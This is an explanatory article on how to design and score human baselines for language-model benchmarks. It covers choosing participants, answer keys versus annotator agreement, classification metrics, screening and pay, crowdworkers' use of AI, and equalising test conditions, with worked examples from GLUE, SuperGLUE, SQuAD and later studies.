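# Designing human baselines for evaluating language models

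## What a human baseline is and how it is scored

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on the same items as an AI model, measured by the same metric. The models here are mostly language models, which take in and produce text, and the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or documents with a recorded correct answer for each. A benchmark score of 85% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because it would be poor on a task that any attentive adult gets right and remarkable on one where specialists score 60%. Researchers collect human baselines to tell these cases apart, often because they want to know whether a model can take over a job that people now do, such as screening documents for relevance.

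To use a figure like "humans score 87%", a reader also needs to know which humans were tested, on what, with what help, and how the score was calculated.

### The people, the items, the conditions and the metric

The choice of people probably matters most. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with human cognition, recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, instead uses 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, and the baseline for a task is the best human attempt at it. Both are legitimate human baselines, but a model could match one and fall far short of the other.

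People should be tested on the same items the model was tested on, or on a random sample of them. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) ask researchers who cannot test people on every item to match the main features of the human and model test sets as closely as they can.

Burnell and colleagues list the test conditions as the instructions, any worked examples, the response format and access to outside tools, and want all of them to be the same for people and models. In *TasteVal*, the experts had the same computing and time budgets and the same AI coding assistant, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

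The choice of metric can change a human baseline score substantially, even when everything else is fixed. SQuAD is a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, in which each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports two human scores for the same set of answers: 77.0% when an answer had to match a reference answer exactly, and 86.8% when partial overlap earned partial credit. The metric also includes the rule for combining several people's results into one score, since the average and the best attempt can differ widely.

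*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, covers many of the same points. It requires developers who publish a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers must also report the summary statistics and any difference between the human test and the model's.

### What a baseline is not

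The answer key is the set of labels that count as correct when people and models are scored. People usually write the key, so it can be confused with a human baseline. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems. TREC's assessors judge which documents are relevant to a query, and their judgments serve as the key for grading the systems. These judgments don't show how well a person would do if graded the same way.

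Agreement is how often annotators, the people who label the items, give the same answer. Measuring it requires no answer key, and two annotators can agree perfectly while both are wrong. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, distinguish accuracy against the truth from agreement with human labels, and criticize many benchmarks for conflating the two. They also prove that if one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right, the average annotator's true accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement between pairs. In a large pool whose members agree with each other on 81% of items, the average member is right at most about 90% of the time, and the real figure could be much lower.

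A human baseline is a score for people doing a task, which differs from human evaluation, where people rate what models produce. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) contains 604 human evaluations from people who worked through open-ended research tasks with a model and judged its problem-solving, its information and the experience of using it. These ratings score the models, so they don't provide a human baseline.

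### When the same five people supply the key and the baseline

The distinction between answer key, agreement and baseline is harder to maintain when money is short. Suppose a lab pays five annotators to label documents as relevant or not and uses their majority vote as the answer key. It then wants a human baseline but has no other annotators.

If the answer key is the annotators' own majority vote, scoring that vote against the key always gives 100%. Scoring each annotator separately also inflates the result, because each annotator's label counts toward the key. Five people who label by flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time on average, but would match an independent key only 50% of the time. This is because, for any one annotator, the other four split two against two in 6 cases out of 16, and that annotator's label then decides the "correct" answer. Careful annotators'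 scores are inflated less, because the other four seldom tie. The inflation is greatest on ambiguous items, where human scores would otherwise be lowest.

One fix is to remove a person's answers from the answer key before scoring that person. Rajpurkar and colleagues did this for SQuAD. They collected at least three answers to each question, treated the second as the human's attempt and kept the others as the key. They fairly describe the resulting 86.8% as "based on interannotator agreement", since it measures agreement between annotators using the model's metric. The figure may also be too low, because a model gets credit for matching any of the reference answers, while the human attempt had one fewer to match. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, judge that the method probably underestimates people.

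*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) removes that imbalance. It leaves out each annotator in turn and compares both the model and the omitted annotator with the remaining annotators, so both are judged against the same reference. A later variant, *AltRA-Test* (2026), works even when different people labelled different items. It repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the mixed panel falls by more than a small margin. With the default prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. Passing means that a model agrees with the panel about as well as a person does, so a model can pass even if it shares a mistake made by the whole panel.

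The cleaner design uses different people to make the answer key and to supply the human score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses chest X-ray data in which five radiologists labelled each of 500 X-rays to make the key, and three other radiologists supplied the human score. A lab with only five annotators could use three for the key and two for the score, but the key would be less reliable.

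### The metrics

Many of the tasks on which researchers compare people with models are flagging tasks, which involve marking the items in a set that belong to some category. For example, an answer key might list 120 of 1,000 documents as relevant. The share that should be flagged, here 12%, is the prevalence. A person reads all 1,000 documents and flags 80. Of those, 72 are relevant and 8 are false alarms, so the person has missed 48 relevant documents.

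| | Relevant in the key | Not relevant in the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person flags it | 72 true positives (TP) | 8 false positives (FP) | 80 |
| Person leaves it | 48 false negatives (FN) | 872 true negatives (TN) | 920 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Every common measure is a way of combining these four counts.

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | This person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all items labelled correctly | (TP + TN) / all items | 94.4% |
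| Precision | Share of flagged items that are relevant | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.90 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of relevant items that the person flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 |
| Specificity | Share of irrelevant items that the person left alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.99 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.72 |

The reader's accuracy is 94.4%, even though they missed four in ten relevant documents. Accuracy is high because 880 of the 1,000 documents are irrelevant, and most of those are easy to rule out. Someone who flagged nothing would still score 88.0%. Specificity is misleadingly high for the same reason. Precision and recall don't count true negatives, and together they show that the documents this reader flags are usually relevant but that the reader misses many others.

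F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. A reader with precision 0.90 and recall 0.60 has an F1 of 0.72, compared with an average of 0.75, so high precision alone can't produce a high F1. F1 is also symmetrical, so a reader with precision 0.60 and recall 0.90 would get the same 0.72. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to report the pattern of false positives and false negatives alongside the headline measure.

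Precision also depends on prevalence, so a person's precision on a balanced sample cannot be compared with a model's precision on the full, imbalanced collection. Elangovan and colleagues calculate the expected scores of someone who has a 90% chance of labelling any given item correctly. Recall is 0.90 whatever the prevalence, but expected precision falls from 0.90 when half the items are positive to 0.50 when a tenth are and 0.08 when one in a hundred is, because a larger negative class produces more false positives for each true positive.

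Measures of agreement run into the same trouble as accuracy, since two people who both leave nearly everything unflagged will agree on nearly everything. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares two sets of labels:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the example, the person flags 8% of the documents as relevant and the key marks 12%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "relevant" for 0.08 × 0.12 of the documents and "not relevant" for 0.92 × 0.88, so they would agree on about 82%. Observed agreement is 94.4%, so kappa is about 0.69. For the reader who flagged nothing, kappa is zero. Researchers mostly use kappa between annotators rather than between a person and a key. Fleiss' kappa extends it to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing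 labels.

Question-answering benchmarks use F1 slightly differently, computing it over the words in a single answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two answers from SQuAD, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the shorter one is the reference answer and a person gives the longer one, two of the person's four words are correct (the scoring ignores "the") and both reference words are present. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, whereas exact matching would give zero. The benchmark takes the highest F1 across the reference answers to each question, then averages over questions. An F1 of 86.8% on SQuAD is therefore not comparable to an F1 of 0.87 on a document-screening task, even though both use the same formula.

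### A bar to pass, or a check on the test

Most people know human baselines as scores for models to beat. GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, did much to make this use common. To find out how much room models had left to improve on GLUE, Nangia and Bowman (2019) tested briefly trained crowdworkers and reported a human score of 87.1 in *Human vs. Muppet*. The best model had passed this score by July 2019, with 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder set of tasks with a human baseline of 89.8. Microsoft's *DeBERTa* (2020) passed the SuperGLUE baseline around the turn of 2021, with 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for several combined.

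Frontier models have since far surpassed crowdworkers. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified tasks from an accounting benchmark built by Barton's company, Mercor, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a player learns unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement quotes the test's maintainers as saying that the model beat their human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels.

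A model can beat the human baseline on a benchmark's average score and still do worse than people on some of its tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed this out for SuperGLUE. The combined DeBERTa system scored 77.5, against 80.0 for people, at telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and 95.9, against 100, at working out what a pronoun refers to.

The other use of a human score is to diagnose problems with the task. El Assadi and colleagues argue that the score is better treated as a signal of how noisy a task is than as an upper limit on performance. If competent, attentive people score 70% against the answer key, the task may be ambiguous, the instructions vague or the key wrong.

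Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, ran this kind of check on nine published benchmarks of social and commonsense judgment. They gave 30 items from each to 117 people recruited online, whose answers matched the key 69.7% of the time on average. On a task that involved telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was only 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Adults are unlikely to be worse than chance at recognising support, and individual items suggest that the key is at fault. For example, the key labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive.

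Using that 45% as the human baseline would make almost any model appear superhuman at social judgment. A model that scored 95% on the same task would have learned to reproduce the answer key, including the labels that most people reject.

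## Which people to recruit and how to prepare them

The people in a human baseline should match the claim researchers want to make with it. A law firm deciding whether a model can replace its trained document reviewers needs scores from trained document reviewers. Scores from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, would only show how the model compares with people the firm would not hire for the job. But specialists cost more and are harder to find, so crowdworkers supply many of the best-known baselines.

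| People tested | What a model's higher score supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | The model does better than online workers with brief instructions | Skill and effort vary a lot |
| Trained annotators | The model does better than people who have learned the project's labelling rules | The score depends on how good the training was |
| Domain experts | The model does better than people who know the subject | Experts are scarce and may not follow the labelling rules |
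| Representative sample of adults | The model does better than a stated share of the population | Few of them do the job in question |
| Best available person | The model does better than anyone tested | The score depends on how many people took part |

Recruiting a different group of people can change how a model compares with humans. CoLA, one of the nine GLUE tasks, involves judging whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. Nangia and Bowman report that their crowdworkers scored 66.4, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the answer key and 0 means no relationship to it. In an earlier study, linguistics PhD students scored 71.3. The best model at the time scored 65.4, so it was 1.0 point behind the crowdworkers and 5.9 behind the students. The students labelled a smaller sample of sentences, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

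Comparing a model with people means very little if the task is far beyond the people tested. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of Russian-language questions about images, audio and video. The human baseline on its university-level science questions is 0.13 out of 1, because it comes from crowdworkers. The open model Qwen2-VL-72B scored about twice that, which is weak evidence about how it compares with anyone who has studied the subject. For other specialist tasks, the team also collected answers from three experts per item. They sensibly chose experts who hadn't helped build the datasets, since a person who wrote a question already knows the answer in the key.

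Experts may match an answer key no better than trained annotators do. A doctor labeling side effects in medical reports may rely on clinical judgment where the key follows a narrower written definition. So experts also need the guidelines and some practice, even if they know far more about the subject than the people who wrote them.

Testing against the best person works well where competition has already identified that person. IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess, and its Watson played the quiz champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at *Jeopardy!*. Declerck and colleagues contrast these matches with language benchmarks, where they think researchers often estimate the human baseline naively or vaguely. Nobody ranks the world's document screeners, so "the best person" usually means the best of those who took the test. A lab could raise or lower this baseline just by changing how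 many people it recruits. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 3 people will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25 will be almost 2.

### A sample of all adults, or of the whole world

In the Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults to capture the full range of human ability. They limit it to people who have finished secondary school because many real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. They suggest reporting the percentage of the sample that an AI system outperforms on each of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning.

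Percentiles are more informative than a single human average, but they need careful reading. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten abilities as matching at least half of the sample, but far fewer than half of people would pass that test. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one ability tend to be good at others, so the share would be higher, but a system that passed would still be much more consistent across abilities than a typical adult. For the top of the range, Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile and mention the sample maximum as a stronger test, though its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

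Recruiting a representative sample of one country's adults is expensive, and recruiting one of the world's population is close to impossible. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how the world's population would score from the results of groups that researchers have already tested. They start with questions that have recorded success rates, taken from five sources that include the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS and a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR. They give a language model each question, its correct answer, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. They then ask the model to predict the success rate of the world's population, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for what people forget after leaving school.

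The predicted rate, p, becomes a difficulty level:

level = −log_B(p)

B is the factor by which the share of people who answer correctly falls with each level. If B is 10, a question that 10% of the world would answer correctly is at level 1, and a question that 1% would answer correctly is at level 2. The aim is to put tests of very different difficulty on one scale, so that "above human level" means the same thing on each.

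The adjustment depends on the language model's predictions, and nobody has scores for the world population to check them against. Romero and colleagues instead tested whether models could predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, the five models they tried had an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for simply using the subgroup's own success rates. On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so the adjustment made the ranking of questions by difficulty less accurate.

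Romero and colleagues expect better models and calibration to close this gap. But their check is easier than the real task, because each subgroup is part of the sample whose results the model has to predict, whereas most of the world's people have never taken any of these tests. They also warn of Western bias in the models and found that errors grow with cultural distance. A model that underestimates people would set the bar too low for every AI system later measured on the scale. The method may be useful for rough comparisons between tests, but the estimated human score it produces is not a human baseline.

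### Skilled workers as the standard

Researchers who want to test whether AI can do a job usually compare it with people who do that job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives software and research tasks to skilled people and records how long they take. A model's "time horizon" is how long people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR also tried tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

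The choice of people affects completion times as well as accuracy. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method, which defines a task's length as the average time of the people who completed it. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual workers would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be about 4 hours or 23. Accounting for people who tried and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they'd be for a typical skilled worker, but this possible bias remains untested.

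In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of people. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of model capabilities. This result is useful to an employer, but the standard is a requirement rather than a measured human score. Epoch would have to grade its employees' work in the same way to learn how often they meet it.

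### From recruitment to the scored test

After choosing a population, researchers have to prepare the recruits to annotate. The GLUE baseline is a good example to work through because Nangia and Bowman used the same procedure for all nine tasks and published the instructions.

"Human vs. Muppet", which estimated human performance on the GLUE benchmark, used crowdworkers hired through a platform called Hybrid. For each task, a worker read a page of instructions and then labelled 20 practice examples, five to a page. After each page, the worker could click a "Show" button to see the correct labels, with their mistakes marked in red. Workers who got at least 65% right could go on to the scored items, where they had the same instructions and a page of frequently asked questions, but no answers. Five different workers labelled each item, and on most tasks the majority label counted as the human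 answer.

Nangia and Bowman took the practice examples from the development set, the data researchers use while building a system, and the scored examples from the test set. This kept practice from revealing the answers to scored items. For most tasks, they sampled 500 test items and collected five labels for each, or 2,500 labels per task.

For the six tasks that had no earlier human score, the SuperGLUE team used a similar procedure with more practice, a stricter admission rule and better pay. They estimated the human score from 100 test items per task. For ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE reading-comprehension task, they reused a score that its creators had collected under very different conditions.

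| | Preparation | Who could take part | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Instructions and 20 practice examples | Anyone who got at least 65% right in practice | About $17, and $7.60 during practice |
| SuperGLUE, six tasks | Instructions and 30 practice examples | Workers at or above the median in practice | $23.75 throughout |
| ReCoRD | Guidelines for first-time workers | Workers in the US, Canada or UK with at least 50 earlier jobs and a 95% approval rate | $3.60 |

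Annotators for *CLUE*, a benchmark of nine Chinese-language tasks, first labelled 30 to 50 practice items, compared their labels with the key and discussed their mistakes with one another until they felt confident (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020). They then labelled 100 test items for each task that had no human score yet.

Discussion should help people spot rules that none of them would have worked out alone. It also makes them less independent, since they may all adopt one persuasive person's mistaken rule. In CLUE, though, large differences between annotators remained after training. One task was to decide whether all the keywords attached to a scientific abstract were genuine, and the three annotators scored 93%, 80% and 67%. The best model scored 82%, higher than two of them. When sorting app descriptions into 119 categories, the annotators scored 54%, 80% and 50%, against 63% for the best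 model. Their scores were close only when working out what pronouns refer to, at 94%, 97% and 95%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the keyword task is difficult because the abstracts are full of unfamiliar jargon. People can learn what the labels mean from fifty practice items, but they won't gain a background in engineering or medicine that way. For a task like this, recruiting people who already know the field would probably help more than longer training.

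### Pay, speed and bonuses

Low pay may reduce human scores by encouraging people to rush. Pay for ReCoRD was $3.60 an hour, about half the US federal minimum wage. Declerck and colleagues suggest that this low rate could be one reason why models beat people so clearly on the task, where people scored 91.7 and the best of the five leading systems scored 96.4.

Higher pay plausibly improves human scores, but this is hard to establish from the published results because the benchmarks that paid more also used different tasks. Better-paid people didn't always outscore the systems, either. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the SuperGLUE team paid $23.75 an hour, and people scored 89.0 while the best of the same systems scored 92.4. A convincing test would give the same items to similar workers at two rates of pay.

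Hourly pay figures can also hide the incentive to hurry. Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount per item, so a careful worker who takes twice as long earns half as much per hour. The suggested pace matters too. Workers on the original SQuAD were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each, at $9 an hour. For the later version, which mixed in questions with no answer, they were advised to spend one minute per question at $10.50 an hour.

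Decent pay is often a small part of a project's cost. If a label takes 20 seconds, the 2,500 labels for one GLUE task take about 14 hours. That work costs about $236 at $17 an hour and $50 at $3.60, before platform fees. The $186 saved by paying the lower rate seems too little to justify leaving readers unsure whether the annotators were trying.

A bonus for accuracy gives people a reason to slow down, but its effect depends on how the researchers define accuracy. If they pay workers for matching the answer key on hidden test items, workers have reason to consider carefully what the people who wrote the key intended. If they pay for matching other workers, a person who notices something that most people miss will lose money by reporting it. Paying for agreement is therefore a bad choice when researchers also want to know how much people really disagree.

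### Writing and testing the instructions

Instructions define the task that people actually do, which may differ from the one in the benchmark's description. Each set of GLUE instructions briefly describes the job, explains each label and gives at least one example. For CoLA, which tests grammatical acceptability, Nangia and Bowman asked crowdworkers to decide from a sentence's fluency whether a native speaker of English had said it. This is easier to understand than the technical idea of acceptability, but the two questions can have different answers, because native speakers make mistakes and learners often produce perfect sentences.

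A short definition is rarely enough for a flagging task. If annotators must find studies relevant to a review of whether exercise reduces depression, for example, the guidelines need to specify whether a study of anxiety counts, how to treat a trial plan with no results yet, and whether a yoga class is exercise. Each rule should come with a borderline example that counts and one that doesn't, since easy examples don't show where the line is. Annotators also need to know what help they may use and how long they should spend.

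Annotators also need to know what to do when they are unsure. Telling them to flag anything that might be relevant will raise recall and lower precision, while telling them to flag only clear cases will do the opposite. If the guidelines don't cover this, each person will choose for themselves, and some of the variation between annotators will come from differences in caution rather than skill.

Expectations about prevalence have a similar effect. People who assume that half the items belong in each category may start flagging doubtful ones when they notice that they have flagged very few. In the GLUE help pages, Nangia and Bowman told workers when a task's labels were balanced, and otherwise reassured them that it was fine to use one label more often than another. The pages for most tasks also explained where the texts came from.

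Researchers pilot instructions because the writers can't easily see what they have left out. In a pilot, researchers ask a few people who had no part in writing the instructions to label perhaps 30 or 50 items and explain their answers. If the labelers disagree with one another, a rule is probably missing or unclear. If they agree with one another but not with the answer key, they may have correctly followed instructions that describe a different task from the one the key records. Pilot items, like practice items, should come from outside the test set.

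In the GLUE task on duplicate questions, workers saw two questions from the website Quora and had to say whether they meant the same thing. Nangia and Bowman found it difficult to write short instructions that matched the labels, and had no access to the material that the dataset's creators had used. The labels count a question about preparing for a job interview and one about preparing for one's *first* job interview as duplicates, but not a question about countries that offer free education to Indian students and one about European countries that do so. A worker who learns from the first pair that a narrower question still counts as a duplicate will get the second wrong.

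People who had seen 20 examples of this task had an F1 of 59.5. BERT, an early language model trained on about 364,000 labelled pairs, had 72.1. When Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on fewer pairs, its F1 was 55.8 with 1,000 and 61.0 with 5,000, so it overtook people somewhere between those two sizes. Much of its original lead probably came from learning how this dataset was labelled, including conventions that nobody had written down.

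After practice with feedback shows them a few surprising labels, annotators can start predicting what the answer key says instead of working out what each question means. This is fair preparation if the model has learned from the same labels and the aim is to predict them. It is less suitable if the aim is to check whether the key is right, because annotators who have learned to reproduce its mistakes will no longer point them out.

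### How screening changes the score

Researchers screen annotators to remove people who can't do the task or aren't trying. To catch the second group, they use attention checks, which are items that anyone who reads them will get right, such as one that asks for a particular answer. A pass mark on practice items also excludes people who try hard and do badly. Both methods raise the human score, but a pass mark also changes which population the score represents.

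The admission rule can change the human baseline obtained from the same pool of workers. If half the workers label 60% of items correctly and the other half 80%, admitting everyone gives a baseline of 70%. The GLUE pass mark of 13 out of 20 would admit about 42% of the weaker workers and 97% of the stronger ones, for a baseline of 74%. The SuperGLUE rule of reaching the median on 30 examples would admit 18% of the weaker workers and 94% of the stronger ones, for a baseline of 77%.

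All of these figures are correct. The lowest describes everyone who signed up, and the highest describes people with some aptitude for the task, who may be the better comparison if employers also screen applicants for the job. Readers can tell which group a figure describes only if the researchers report how many people applied and how many passed the screening.

Nangia and Bowman set their pass mark low to encourage reasonable effort. They couldn't have relied on a higher one, because workers could change their practice answers after pressing "Show". Even if workers couldn't do this, 13% of people guessing at random on a two-choice task would get 13 or more out of 20. The approval-rate rule for ReCoRD is even less informative about ability, since it shows only that earlier clients accepted a person's work on other tasks.

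The screening items must be different from the scored ones. For example, every worker might have the same long-run accuracy of 75%. If researchers give them 30 items, keep everyone at or above the median, and report those workers' scores on the same 30 items, the baseline will be about 81%. The extra 6 points are luck and would disappear on a new set of items.

Removing people after they have done the work is riskier, particularly if the test is whether they agree with everyone else. In the Russian multimodal benchmark, Chervyakov and colleagues mixed in control tasks with known answers, and each wrong answer lowered the annotator's skill score. They later removed annotators who both kept making errors and didn't match the majority vote. Requiring both is better than using disagreement alone, because someone who gets the control tasks right can differ from the majority and stay in.

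Disagreement alone is a poor reason to remove someone. Suppose ten annotators label posts as abusive, and they split six to four on whether a quoted insult counts. On those posts, 21 of the 45 pairs of annotators agree, or 47%. If the researchers drop the four in the minority, agreement rises to 100% without anyone changing their mind. The human baseline will look precise and unanimous on the items where people were most divided, and if the answer key matches the minority's labels, the baseline will also be too low. A safer approach is to set the exclusion rules before collecting any data, use control items with undisputed answers, and report the score with and without the people removed.

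### Annotators who use a language model

Crowdworkers can also paste the items into a language model and submit its answers, in which case the baseline partly measures AI. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers they had hired to summarize medical abstracts used a language model. In a follow-up study that year, Veselovsky and a larger group found a rate of about 30% on a summarizing task when workers got no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

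These rates may not apply to labelling in late 2026. Labelling a short text takes less effort than writing a summary, so people have less to gain from a model's help. But models are now far better, and many more people use them. Model use is also harder to detect in labels than in summaries, because labels contain no prose to check for signs of machine writing.

Ordinary screening makes the problem worse, because a good model will pass an attention check and a practice test. In the earlier example, workers score either 60% or 80%. If 30% of applicants instead use a model that is right 95% of the time, nearly all of them will pass the GLUE test, and they will make up about 38% of those admitted. The baseline will then be 82% rather than 74%, and a researcher who doesn't know that some workers used a model will conclude that people are 13 points behind the model when the true gap is 21.

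The contamination can also hide the model's mistakes. If many annotators copy its answers, they will get the same items wrong, and its errors will look typical of people. Researchers can check for this by including a few items that most unaided people get right and popular models get wrong. A stronger check is to have similar workers do the task under supervision, without access to AI, and compare their scores with those of the unsupervised workers.

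## Giving people and models the same task

Even carefully chosen and trained people give a misleading baseline if their version of the task is harder or easier than the model's. Suppose a person has 24 seconds to answer each question, while a model can take as long as it needs and search the web. A higher score for the model would then be weak evidence that it is better at answering questions. Conditions are equal when people and models get the same items, information and help, and when evaluators score their answers by the same rules.

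### Eight conditions to compare

| Condition | What counts as equal | Whom a mismatch favours |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Both answer the same items | The side with easier items, or neither on average if one side answers a random sample |
| Background information | Both get the same documents, definitions and context | Usually the side that gets more |
| Worked examples | Both see the same solved examples | The side that sees more, often models that have trained on the task |
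| Tools | Both may use the same search engine, calculator, code or notes | The side with better tools |
| Time | Neither side has to stop before it has finished | Usually models, because a limit in minutes rarely affects them |
| Attempts | Both get the same number of tries, scored the same way | The side with more tries |
| Answer format | Both answer in a form that they can produce easily | The side more used to the format, often models that have trained on the answer key |
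| Option to abstain | Both may skip items, at the same cost | The side that guesses, if a skipped item scores zero; the side that skips, if skipped items don't count |

A cap on how much text a model may generate while reasoning is similar to a time limit for people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a model can solve a problem it previously failed just because it is allowed a longer chain of reasoning. A test that gives people unlimited time but limits the model to a few hundred words therefore favours the people.

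Extra attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each item and gets five independent tries, with credit if any of them is right, its expected score is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. An equally able person who answers once has an expected score of 60%. The gain is usually smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts aren't independent. Trying many prompts and reporting only the best score also gives a model extra attempts, though less visibly.

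The effect of abstaining depends on the scoring. Suppose a person and a model can each answer 70 of 100 four-choice questions correctly without guessing. The person leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70%. The model guesses on them and scores 77.5% on average. If the researchers score only the questions that each side answered, the person gets 100% and the model still averages 77.5%.

The answer format can hide a model's abilities. In 2024 experiments described by Millière and Rathkopf, Hu and Frank tested whether models could tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". They either asked the model which sentence was better or checked which one it gave a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because the model didn't also have to give an explicit verdict on grammar. Researchers can't get probabilities from people this way, so a study that uses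 the second method has to test people and models in different formats.

### Unequal tests in SuperGLUE

In a 2023 review, Declerck and colleagues found that people and models had answered different sets of items on seven of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. The models answered every test item. On five of the tasks, people answered only 100 items, which was 40% of the smallest of these test sets and 3% of the largest, BoolQ. They answered 300 of 1,400 items on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and 500 of 3,000 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

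This may not be the most serious problem with the comparison, although Declerck and colleagues call it the most glaring. Because these samples were random, the mismatch favours neither side on average and mainly makes the human score less certain. On BoolQ, the best system led people by 3.4 points, or three to four questions in a sample of 100. Scoring the models on the same 100 questions would help, but only SuperGLUE's maintainers could do this because the test answers are private.

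Differences in information and examples are worse because they push the result in one direction. WiC's answer key follows the word senses in dictionaries and similar resources, but its creators didn't show people the definitions. They wanted people to face the same difficulty as models that learn without labelled examples. But the top systems in the SuperGLUE rankings had trained on labelled examples of the task. People still beat the best of them by 2.3 points, so people's real advantage was probably larger.

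On another task, CommitmentBank, the systems may have learned a shortcut from examples. In one item, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the question is whether it follows that they should. The answer key marks this as false. A careful person may choose the neutral answer because one speaker's opinion doesn't settle the matter. Declerck and colleagues found that the key usually marks a statement as false when the text negates it with "don't think" or a similar phrase. A system trained on hundreds of examples can learn this pattern without working out what the text implies.

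### Matching the items and information

Researchers can fix some mismatches after collecting the data. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) compared how well 73 people and more than 40 model setups could tell whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Each person labelled 48 of the 174 comments, while the models labelled them all. The best person scored 95.7% and the best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%.

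Hartmann then rescored the models on only the comments this person had labelled. The top model score fell to 89.9%, so the person's lead grew from 1.2 points to 5.8. These comments seem to have been harder than average for the models. The corrected lead is still uncertain, because it amounts to about three answers. Luck probably raised both scores too, since one is the best of 73 people and the other is the best of more than 40 setups. Hartmann didn't repeat the correction for the other 72 people.

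The people and the models got the same 250-word explanation of the categories, but only the people also worked through ten practice comments. Hartmann thought the practice comments mostly served to explain the annotation software and would have cluttered the models' prompts. This is plausible, but it would be easy to check by giving the comments to one of the models.

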